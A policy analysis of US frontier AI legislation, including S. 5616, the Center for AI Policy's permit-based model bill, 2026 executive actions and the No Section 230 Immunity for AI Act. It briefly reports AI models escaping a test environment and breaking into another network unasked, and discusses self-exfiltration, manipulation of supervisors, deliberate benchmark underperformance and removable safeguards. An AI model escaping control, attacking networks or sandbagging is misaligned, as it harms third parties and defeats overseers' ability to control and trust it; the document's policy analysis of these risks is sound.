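In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. Five Democratic senators described the incident in a letter the next month, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A review under S. 5616 would not have started, because OpenAI was not releasing anything.

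The bill would require developers to follow some federal standards before release, including standards for red-teaming during training and for protecting model weights. These standards might have made such an escape less likely, if they applied to unreleased models at all.

#### A model that must already be available

It is not clear that they would. The bill covers a model only if it meets three conditions. The model must exceed 10^26 operations. It must be general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States".

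The third condition appears to exempt a model from pre-release review until it has been released, because users normally can't access an unreleased model. The framework had no such condition. The sponsors may have added it to cover foreign companies whose models Americans can use, but not those that stay out of the American market.

A court would probably try to avoid a reading that makes most of the bill pointless. It could treat the company's own employees as users, in which case the training standards would apply as soon as American staff could run the model. Or it could read "is accessible" as "will be accessible", which seems closer to what the sponsors wanted. That reading would preserve the review before release but exempt any model that the company meant to keep for itself, even the most powerful ones.

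The definition of a developer, by contrast, is too broad, because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, that is, trains it a little further for a particular purpose. A five-person startup that adapted a large open-weight model to answer tax questions would have to follow the federal security standards and run the weapons evaluation before selling its product. Yet the bill opens by saying that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market.

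### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

The operation count measures the computing used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised this when the senators asked for comments. According to MIRI's *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), algorithmic progress halves the computing needed to reach a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one at the threshold in December 2024 would need about 1.25 × 10^25 operations by December 2026, an eighth of the threshold, and S. 5616 would exempt it.

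MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the number quickly. The bill instead requires the secretary of commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models can do. The sponsors may have intended more, because they included an exception to the 10^26 definition for an "alternate definition", but the passage on that alternate definition only provides for recommendations. Congress would have to pass another law for each change, and three halvings would go by between recommendations.

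The threshold is weakest for specialized biology models. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. S. 5616 covers models designed to produce outputs about biology only if they exceed 10^26 operations, a thousand times as many. A model for designing new viral proteins could use a hundred times as much computing as Biden's threshold and still be exempt.

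Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only determines which models are tested, and that the test then checks for actual danger. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to go through an evaluation and perhaps wait a few months, while a dangerous model below it is exempt from testing. That is a good reason to set the threshold low and make the first test quick, which the senators did not do.

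MIRI thought capability thresholds would be better but conceded that nobody can know a model's capabilities before training it. This was a strong argument for using compute in the framework, where the first duty came before training, but it is weaker in the bill, where the main duty comes just before release and the developer can test the finished model. Officials would still need a way to decide who must run the tests, since they could not reasonably require every student who trains a small model to check whether it can help make nerve agents. A compute threshold a hundred times lower, followed by a short capability test, would do this better than the 10^26 threshold alone.

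### Could the office keep up?

In its first year, the office would have to write the evaluation, baseline, rubrics, red-teaming standards and reporting procedures. It would also have to write rules for companies that sell advanced chips or cloud computing to foreign customers. Much of this work would have to wait until the Senate confirmed an under secretary, which might take months. The office would also have to compete with AI companies to hire experts who could design a good test for biological weapons risks.

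To make hiring easier, the bill would exempt up to 50 positions from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. The Center for AI Policy described this as a team of 50 technical experts, but the office could also hire other staff under the normal rules. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overhead, the authorized $50 million would pay for 50 people for four years, with nothing left for computing, secure buildings or outside specialists.

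The number of reviews would be small at first. If five companies each released four covered models a year and the office spent 90 days reviewing each model, it would have about five reviews in progress at any time. It could assign ten of the 50 experts to each, which seems manageable. But as training becomes cheaper, more companies would cross a fixed threshold, and every company that fine-tunes their models would also have to send a notice.

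The office would save time by scoring developers' accounts of their own tests instead of repeating the tests, but its reviews would miss more and be less reliable. A company that wants a good score can word its questions poorly or stop as soon as the model refuses. MIRI had asked the senators to require external audits by the regulator or another organization, but the bill does not. Reviewers could demand more material, but the bill does not expressly let them run their own tests.

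Supporters answered the worry about delay by pointing to the 90-day limit. The Center for AI Policy thought the bill would hinder innovation little or not at all. The wait would indeed do little harm to a company whose model passes the first review, since it can prepare its marketing and keep improving the model in the meantime. But the White House later cut a 90-day review period to 30 days in the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

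The framework included notice before training, but the bill dropped it. That notice would make the 30-day limit easier to meet, because officials could start before the model is finished.

### Would review help China?

If American companies must wait for approval and Chinese companies need not, the Chinese companies could catch up. In May 2026, Trump postponed a ceremony for signing an executive order on vetting AI models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Romney's group anticipated this objection. Their bill states that the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that the domestic industry keeps its advantage, and its title expresses the same aim.

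The effect of a delay on competition depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese models are six months behind, a 90-day review halves the American lead in the market but not in research, because S. 5616 would let a company keep using its new model internally and begin training the next one. The exemption for internal use is therefore the best answer to the competition objection, but it is also the bill's largest safety gap. If senators closed it, the bill would slow American companies more.

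Refusing a model would do more harm than delaying it. At MIRI's rate of algorithmic progress, the computing needed to match the blocked model would fall by more than half during the 280 days of the worked example. Competitors abroad could build an equivalent much more easily while the American version stayed off the market.

The bill also covers Chinese models, because it applies to anyone who offers a covered model to American users. But a federal court would struggle to fine or imprison a developer in Beijing, and could do little about weights on a foreign website. The rules for chip sellers and cloud companies are more practical. These companies would have to record a foreign customer's name, its real owners and where it would use the equipment, and report transactions that could threaten national security. That could slow foreign competitors without delaying American ones.

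The senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 argued that unpredictable restrictions help China more than clear rules would. Customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one. The senators noted that a blacklisted Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline that June. A share price only reflects what investors expected, and the senators gave no figures for customers who switched. Still, their argument is consistent with how businesses usually choose suppliers, and it is a reason to prefer a statute with deadlines and appeals over improvised orders.

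### Loss of control

MIRI mainly objected that the framework dealt only with people misusing models. It wanted the evaluations to also test for what AI companies call risks from model autonomy, in which a model does harm that no user asked for. Its examples included a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying its own weights to another computer, or manipulating the people supervising it. MIRI also wanted these tests to start during training, since such a model could cause harm before anyone decided to release it.

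MIRI admitted that the tests would be hard to design. Experts can test for misuse by choosing a dangerous task and seeing whether a person can complete it with the model's help. Testing for autonomy would require knowing everything the model might do by itself, which no one can reliably find out. MIRI thought this was a reason to start the research early.

The bill took the opposite approach seven months later. It would forbid the under secretary from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Even the baseline assumes a human attacker, because it measures what "a person" could do without the model. The office would study unforeseen risks for Congress, but the first study would not be due for three years.

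There is a reasonable case for keeping the list short. A company can prepare for an evaluation if it knows what will be tested, and a fixed list prevents the regulator from judging a chatbot's politics. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent could also probably agree more easily on the danger of nerve agents than on the danger of AI escaping human control, which many people in 2024 still regarded as science fiction.

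The list might also cover some autonomous behavior indirectly. A model that can break into networks without being asked can also do it on request, so a good cyber test would detect the ability. But the two behaviors need different safeguards. A developer could satisfy the office by training the model to refuse requests from criminals, which would do little to stop a model that attacks a network without any request. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company without being asked to. That incident makes it hard to defend a rule that would forbid officials to test for such behavior, even if they would not yet know how to test for it well.

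MIRI also warned that developers can remove a model's trained refusals with a little more training. MIRI wanted officials to judge a model with public weights as though it had no such safeguards. The bill leaves that question to the rubrics.

### Export controls and voluntary review in 2026

S. 5616 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Seventeen months later, the executive branch began doing some of what the bill proposed, without a statute.

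Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to submit their most advanced models before release for a national security review lasting up to a month. Participation is voluntary. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat argued that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath worried instead about the president's discretion, and thought the order would let officials bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Events over the next few weeks gave some support to both arguments.

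On June 12 the Commerce Department used a rarely used export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be what Senator Mark Warner's office called "a narrow jailbreak finding", meaning that someone had found a way around the safeguards.

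The two sides then negotiated in private for eighteen days. On June 26 the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, much as the restricted license in Romney's framework would have done. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. After talks with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26.

The government had shown that it could stop a frontier model quickly. S. 5616 would have been slower and might not have applied, since people were already using Anthropic's models. But it would have given the company an explanation, a second review and an appeal, all with deadlines. Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration in August for similar protections, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, timelines and reconsideration. They wanted Congress to put the system into law.

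PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the AI industry had also come to miss the Biden approach. Companies that had opposed reporting rules now faced a review whose terms could change from week to week.

By October the administration still had not published the framework for its voluntary reviews. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. That description seems fair, because a company will hesitate to decline a voluntary review if it knows that officials can shut its model down with an export order.

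### The Senate returns to the idea

Several senators tried to replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one. In July 2026, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, to require government testing before deployment (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, 2026). Developers would give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. Because the government would hold the weights, it could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's, as under S. 5616. But storing the weights at the NSA would also give spies another place to steal them from.

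On September 29 Warner tried to pass a shorter bill by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. His cosponsor Brian Schatz of Hawaii doubted that companies heading for enormous stock offerings would restrain themselves voluntarily.

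Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to it. He argued that it gave the board and the department too much power and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and warned against legislating too quickly.

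Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would go further than Warner's by letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

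Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the senators were also considering a duty of care. The secretary of commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

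How well a power to block releases works could depend on the role of the courts. If the government must persuade a judge first, a developer might publish the weights while the case is pending. If the government can block the release immediately and the company must sue to lift the block, the model stays private, but an official's mistake could cost the company months of sales. S. 5616 leaned toward this second arrangement, with the secretary of commerce hearing the first appeal. A short automatic pause followed by a quick hearing before a judge would meet much of Cruz's objection while keeping the model private in the meantime.

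| Measure | Who examines the model | Time before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Commerce Department office, using the developer's tests | Up to 90 days for a first review | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal government | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Signed; framework unpublished in October |
| S. 5061, July 2026 | NSA | At least 21 days | Introduced |
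| AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | Board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days | Cruz blocked unanimous consent |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | No agreed text by September 29 |

The talks had stopped by the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. He told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Schatz also thought the Senate should take the matter up then, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. Trump had suggested that he would not sign a bill, because he thought existing powers were adequate.

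In September, ARI and its co-signers had urged the Senate to require more examination of models both before companies use them internally and before they release them, which would close the gap in S. 5616. On October 7, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing would also address dangers that appear after release. Like Romney's letter of April 2024, Cantwell's plan was a framework that she would need to turn into a bill before the Senate could vote on it.

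## The Center for AI Policy's model bill: permits for training, holding and releasing models

On April 9, 2024, a week before Romney's group released its framework, the Center for AI Policy published a much stricter model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required a company to get federal permission to assemble the computers for a frontier model, train the model, keep its weights and release it. The bill was the strictest detailed text that anyone offered Congress in the period. The center, an advocacy group, hoped congressional offices would borrow some or all of it, but no member introduced it.

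Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued in the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the dangers of advanced AI. He also wanted the government to be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* is the most thorough public commentary on the bill, going section by section and quoting many of its clauses. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, shares the group's fears and criticizes the bill as someone who wants some kind of law.

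### Four levels of concern

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would sort AI systems into four levels.

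| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, but not in a higher level | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
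| Extremely high | To be defined by the agency within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the one in the Romney bill. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^24 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should be higher. But crossing it only triggers registration and testing, and the more burdensome duties depend mostly on what a model can do.

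A medium-concern model moves up a level if it scores 80 percent on any of several benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. If it scores 74 percent in March and 81 percent in April, the developer must report the result and stop training. This rule addresses a weakness of the Romney bill's fixed threshold, but it also gives developers a reason to make their models do badly on purpose. The bill would make that a misdemeanor, though Mowshowitz wanted it to be a felony.

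For extremely high-concern systems, the agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was safely aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to copy itself or help make weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought that no such system could pass with existing techniques, so the rules for this level would in practice be a ban until someone invented better ones.

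### One model, four permits

A company planning to spend $400 million training a general-purpose model to rival the best on the market would know that the model will be near the frontier, so it would apply for permits from the start.

The hardware permit would cover one cluster of machines. The agency would score the company's cybersecurity, its protection against theft and its checks on customers who rent the machines. A refusal would stop the project before training, and would cost the company relatively little if it had not yet bought its chips. If the company later expanded the cluster substantially, it would have to apply again.

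To get a training permit, a company must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory that predicts how they will develop. It also needs a fixed computing budget, safeguards against the model escaping during training, and a plan for responding if the predictions fail, including a complete halt. A company that is refused a permit cannot train the model, even if it already has an expensive cluster. A company with a permit might still have to stop partway through training if the model became much better at hacking than forecast.

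The company would next need a permit to possess the weights, and each permit would cover only one set. The company would have to show that it can prevent theft and limit access to people with the right permits. The agency would also consider how dangerous the weights are, which nobody can know for certain until training ends. It could therefore refuse the permit after the company had spent its $400 million, and the company would not be allowed to keep the weights.

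The deployment permit would cover a final version of the model and a specific set of users. The company would need evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, along with plans for tracing its use, monitoring it and shutting it down. The agency would consider whether the model could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, spread by itself or speed up AI development. If the agency refused the permit, the company could not put the model on the market. It could still hold the weights, but whether it could use the model internally might depend on whether its own engineers count as a set of users.

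The early permits are the bill's main advantage over Romney's, which would have reviewed a model only before release. OpenAI was not trying to release the models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026. A training permit would at least have forced officials and the company to discuss escape beforehand.

The obvious drawback of these permits is delay. Three human officials, picked at random from the agency's "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. Four decisions could take 240 days in total, though the company could build its data center while some of them were pending. The bill also accounts for the possibility that the agency might lack the capacity to meet its own deadline. A company would have to apply again if the model or its users changed substantially.

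The bill would create a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized products such as fraud detection, self-driving cars and weather forecasting. Mowshowitz was uneasy that the list included image generators and thought eligibility should depend on what a system can do. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, saw a related loophole, since a model trained for a narrow purpose such as economic forecasting might need to understand the world so broadly that it acquired general abilities.

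### Scores without a pass mark

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes how the panels would decide. The bill lists factors for them to score but leaves the agency to set the scoring rules and the standard for approval. A company could spend months improving its plans based on the list and still not know whether they were good enough. The agency could also require insurance, outside audits or limits on computing, and a panel could attach conditions to its approval.

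Some factors concern the applicant more than the model, including the applicant's reputation and demonstrated ability to forecast what its models will do. Unlike an established developer, a new one has no record to show. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or punish a company they disliked.

He also saw why the drafters wanted it. If meeting written requirements guarantees a permit, a reckless company can hire lawyers to satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. Rules strict enough to make that company safe would be needlessly harsh on everyone else. The dilemma is real, but the bill leaves more to discretion than it needs to. Congress could set firm minimums for physical security and protection of the weights, where good practice is fairly well understood, and leave discretion for harder matters such as alignment.

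A company refused a permit could appeal to a board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to a court. Mowshowitz thought this guarded against the wrong mistake, since the company gets several chances to overturn a refusal while the public has less protection against a bad approval. Robins noted that the bill also gives a second official inside the agency legal standing to contest decisions that are not cautious enough, although confidentiality rules might hinder that official.

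### Prison terms and emergency powers

Training a model after being refused a permit would be a felony, as would knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application or defying an emergency order. Mowshowitz puts the sentence at 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. He pointed out that this creates a bad incentive, because a developer who expects a refusal risks a much lighter penalty by never applying. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for much of the harm their systems cause.

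The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called these powers dictatorial in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the administrator alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months, and that guards could remove people from buildings. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The two figures may both come from the same provision, with six months as the limit if the president approves. Even on Green-Lowe's account, an unelected official could stop every frontier developer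 for two months. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act of 2026 are much more restrained.

Mowshowitz also disliked emergency powers, but he argued that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would act whether or not the law granted them. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 supports this. His argument is a good reason to have some emergency law, but it doesn't justify one this broad.

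Chilson's most specific complaint was about a provision on reissuing canceled rules. When Congress cancels a federal agency's new rule, the agency may not reissue one that is "substantially the same". Under the model bill, changing one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent would make a rule different enough. If Congress canceled a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could bring it back with a $1.2 million fine. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson and wanted to delete the provision. The bill would also stop courts from weakening or setting aside a stricter definition or scoring rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

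### Would the permits be unconstitutional?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government rule that bans speech, or requires permission for it, before it occurs. American courts are much less willing to allow prior restraint than punishment afterwards. Duffield's objection therefore depends on whether building or releasing a model counts as speech.

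#### Code and weights

The best-known precedent dates from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He won in a district court and again in the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion has no legal force, but it has influenced other courts. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

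*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that these cases do not protect weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and they are used mainly to give a computer instructions. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation.

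Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech, which its developers choose much as an editor does. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. On readability, he notes that a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it. In his view, any law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. This would apply to the bill's threshold of 10^24 operations, which is a rule about size.

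Rozenshtein has the better argument about raw weights, since almost nobody downloads them to learn what their creator thinks. But his argument does not settle whether the government may keep everyone from using a model. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents, because cautious sellers would then stock fewer lawful books. Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks burdens on AI companies restrict the public in the same way. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument, writing that the government could not ban a video game merely because its machine code is not speech. But he notes that most people use AI models through the cloud and don't need the weights. Refusing a deployment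 permit would also cut off cloud access, so it is harder to defend than limiting downloads.

Courts have not resolved whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that the answers are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment gives AI some protection as a tool that helps people speak and listen, like a loudspeaker.

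#### When a license can survive

Requiring a license to release a model could be constitutional even if the release is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts accept some licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards for approval, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to the courts and makes the government justify a refusal. Scher works at MIRI, which favors much stricter limits on AI, but the conditions come from Supreme Court cases.

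The model bill gives companies access to the courts and sets a 60-day deadline, which helps its constitutional case if the agency can meet it. But its standards are very unclear, and the applicant has to persuade the panel. The open-ended scoring that Mowshowitz criticized as bad policy is therefore also the bill's greatest constitutional weakness.

A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of their answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the rule could survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without proof of an imminent attack. They are less confident about a rule on loss of control, a risk some judges may find too speculative.

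Duffield's "abjectly" is too strong, because the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The hardware permit would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, since computers are not speech. The deployment permit would be at serious risk as written, but Congress could greatly improve the permit's chances by publishing passing scores and requiring the agency to justify each refusal.

Under the bill's severability clause, if part of the law is unconstitutional, courts should rewrite that part so that it reduces risks as far as the Constitution permits. Matthew Mittelsteadt, another critic, summarized the clause as almost literally saying that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". This exaggerates, because the rewritten part would still have to be constitutional. Mowshowitz liked the idea but conceded that American law does not normally let judges rewrite statutes, so the clause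 is probably less useful than its drafters hoped.

The constitutional question became urgent after the government moved against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, though he expected national security arguments to make the lawsuits difficult.

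### Why open-weight models would struggle to qualify

Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot trace who uses it, block it in particular countries, prevent people from modifying it or shut it down. Users can also train away its safeguards, so evidence that the original was well aligned is of little use. Mowshowitz counted eight original criteria for a deployment permit and concluded that an open-weight model would fail five.

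The bill does not acknowledge this conflict. It requires panels to weigh the benefits of open development fairly and forbids them from automatically refusing a permit for an open model. Mowshowitz thought this made little sense, because a panel that applied the criteria honestly would have to refuse a permit for a high-concern open model anyway.

Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify all their users and confirm that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim false and pointed to the bill's fee exemption and its promise of fair treatment. His reply largely fails to address the objection, because a free application does not help a developer who cannot meet the criteria. But Chilson exaggerated the bill's reach, since low-concern projects would have no duties under it.

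Defenders of open models dispute that openness makes AI dangerous. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a Commerce Department inquiry, argued that decades of experience with open-source software contradict the idea. The comparison is only partly convincing. Maintainers of open software can publish a fix for a flaw, and users will want to install it, but a criminal who downloaded a model for help with nerve agents has no reason to accept a safer version.

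A better argument against the bill is that its restrictions would reduce transparency. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the inquiry, acknowledged in *Policy Approaches* that limits on publishing weights would have this effect, though they could also make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival countries. The model bill would have this effect very widely because its high-concern level includes any model near the frontier, even one in which nobody has found a dangerous capability. A rule limited to demonstrated dangers would leave many more open models unrestricted.

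In August 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary review, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The article suggests two reasons: a safety review achieves little if users can remove the safeguards, and officials want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Mowshowitz started from the same fact about safeguards but concluded that the most dangerous open models should be illegal.

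### The 2025 rewrite

The Center for AI Policy soon made smaller requests. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (July 2024), it cited the shortened election-year calendar and asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. On April 29, 2025, it proposed permits again in a new model bill, the Responsible AI Act.

The rewritten bill exempts narrow systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025). The imaginary company with the $400 million model would no longer need a permit. This addresses much of the complaint about burdens on smaller firms, but a fixed dollar limit will exempt increasingly capable models as training gets cheaper.

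Independent private auditors would also take over much of the work, and would have to certify that a model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe before its developer could get a deployment permit. A renamed agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. Under the 2024 text, outside audits were only one of the precautions the agency could require. The new version also sets minimum security standards for AI data centers and provides compensation for innocent parties after an emergency intervention.

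The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the rewritten bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". The group invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill without giving it credit. The FRONTIER Act later divided the work between private verifiers and a federal office in a similar way, but without the permits.

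## The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

S. 1993, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in June 2023, was meant to make AI companies easier to sue without setting up a permit system or a new agency. According to his office, Hawley did not want Congress to repeat with generative AI "the same mistakes" he thought it had made with social media. The bill is about a page long and gives developers no new duties. It would only take away a defense, Section 230 immunity, that AI companies might raise in court, and lawyers disagreed about whether the companies had that defense at all.

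### What Section 230 protects

Section 230's main provision stops courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel (a false written or recorded statement that damages someone's reputation), the user is liable for it and Meta is not, as Reason explains. A newspaper that prints the same statement in a reader's letter has no such protection.

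Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helps to create. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*. Many courts therefore ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how courts have applied this test. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, Section 230 protected the site's blank text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, but not the search and email systems the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children. In another lawsuit, a Google search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case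 of indecency with a child. Section 230 protected Google because it had made only small automatic changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces.

Unlike a text box or a search result, a chatbot writes new sentences. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and former congressman Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, think this puts chatbots outside the law's protection. They argue that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that ChatGPT creates content by definition (Wyden and Cox, 2023). In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Cox gave the example of ChatGPT falsely accusing a law professor of sexually harassing a student and citing a newspaper article as evidence. He said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to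 GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*.

Jess Miers, a lawyer who specializes in Section 230, argued the opposite in 2023. A chatbot writes only when a user prompts it, and it predicts its words from text that other people wrote. In her view, this makes it much like a search engine or autocomplete. Two federal trial courts had already held that Section 230 protects search engines' automatic suggestions.

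Wyden and Cox's view of the law they wrote 27 years earlier does not bind a court, but they have the better argument about invented statements. If nobody had accused the professor before ChatGPT did, it is hard to name another person who provided the accusation. Miers's argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a false story from a newspaper's website. The Congressional Research Service expected Section 230 protection to vary with the product and the claim, and no court had ruled on the question by the end of 2023.

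### The bill's two clauses

The first clause of the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would add an exception to Section 230, and the second defines generative AI.

The exception covers any civil claim or criminal charge under federal or state law. Section 230 already allows federal criminal prosecutions and intellectual property claims, so the exception would mainly affect state prosecutions and civil suits for wrongs such as libel and negligence. Providers of online services would lose protection, but their users would not.

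A provider would lose Section 230 protection if the conduct behind the claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by its service. OpenAI provides generative AI when it offers ChatGPT, and a social network uses it when a language model helps choose which posts to recommend. "Involves" is a broad term, so a provider could lose protection even if the AI neither caused the harm nor wrote anything unlawful.

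Suppose someone writes a libel with ChatGPT and posts it on Facebook. Meta would keep its Section 230 immunity because it did not provide that AI. If the person had used Meta's own chatbot, or if a language model at Meta had recommended the post to other users, Meta could lose its immunity for the same post.

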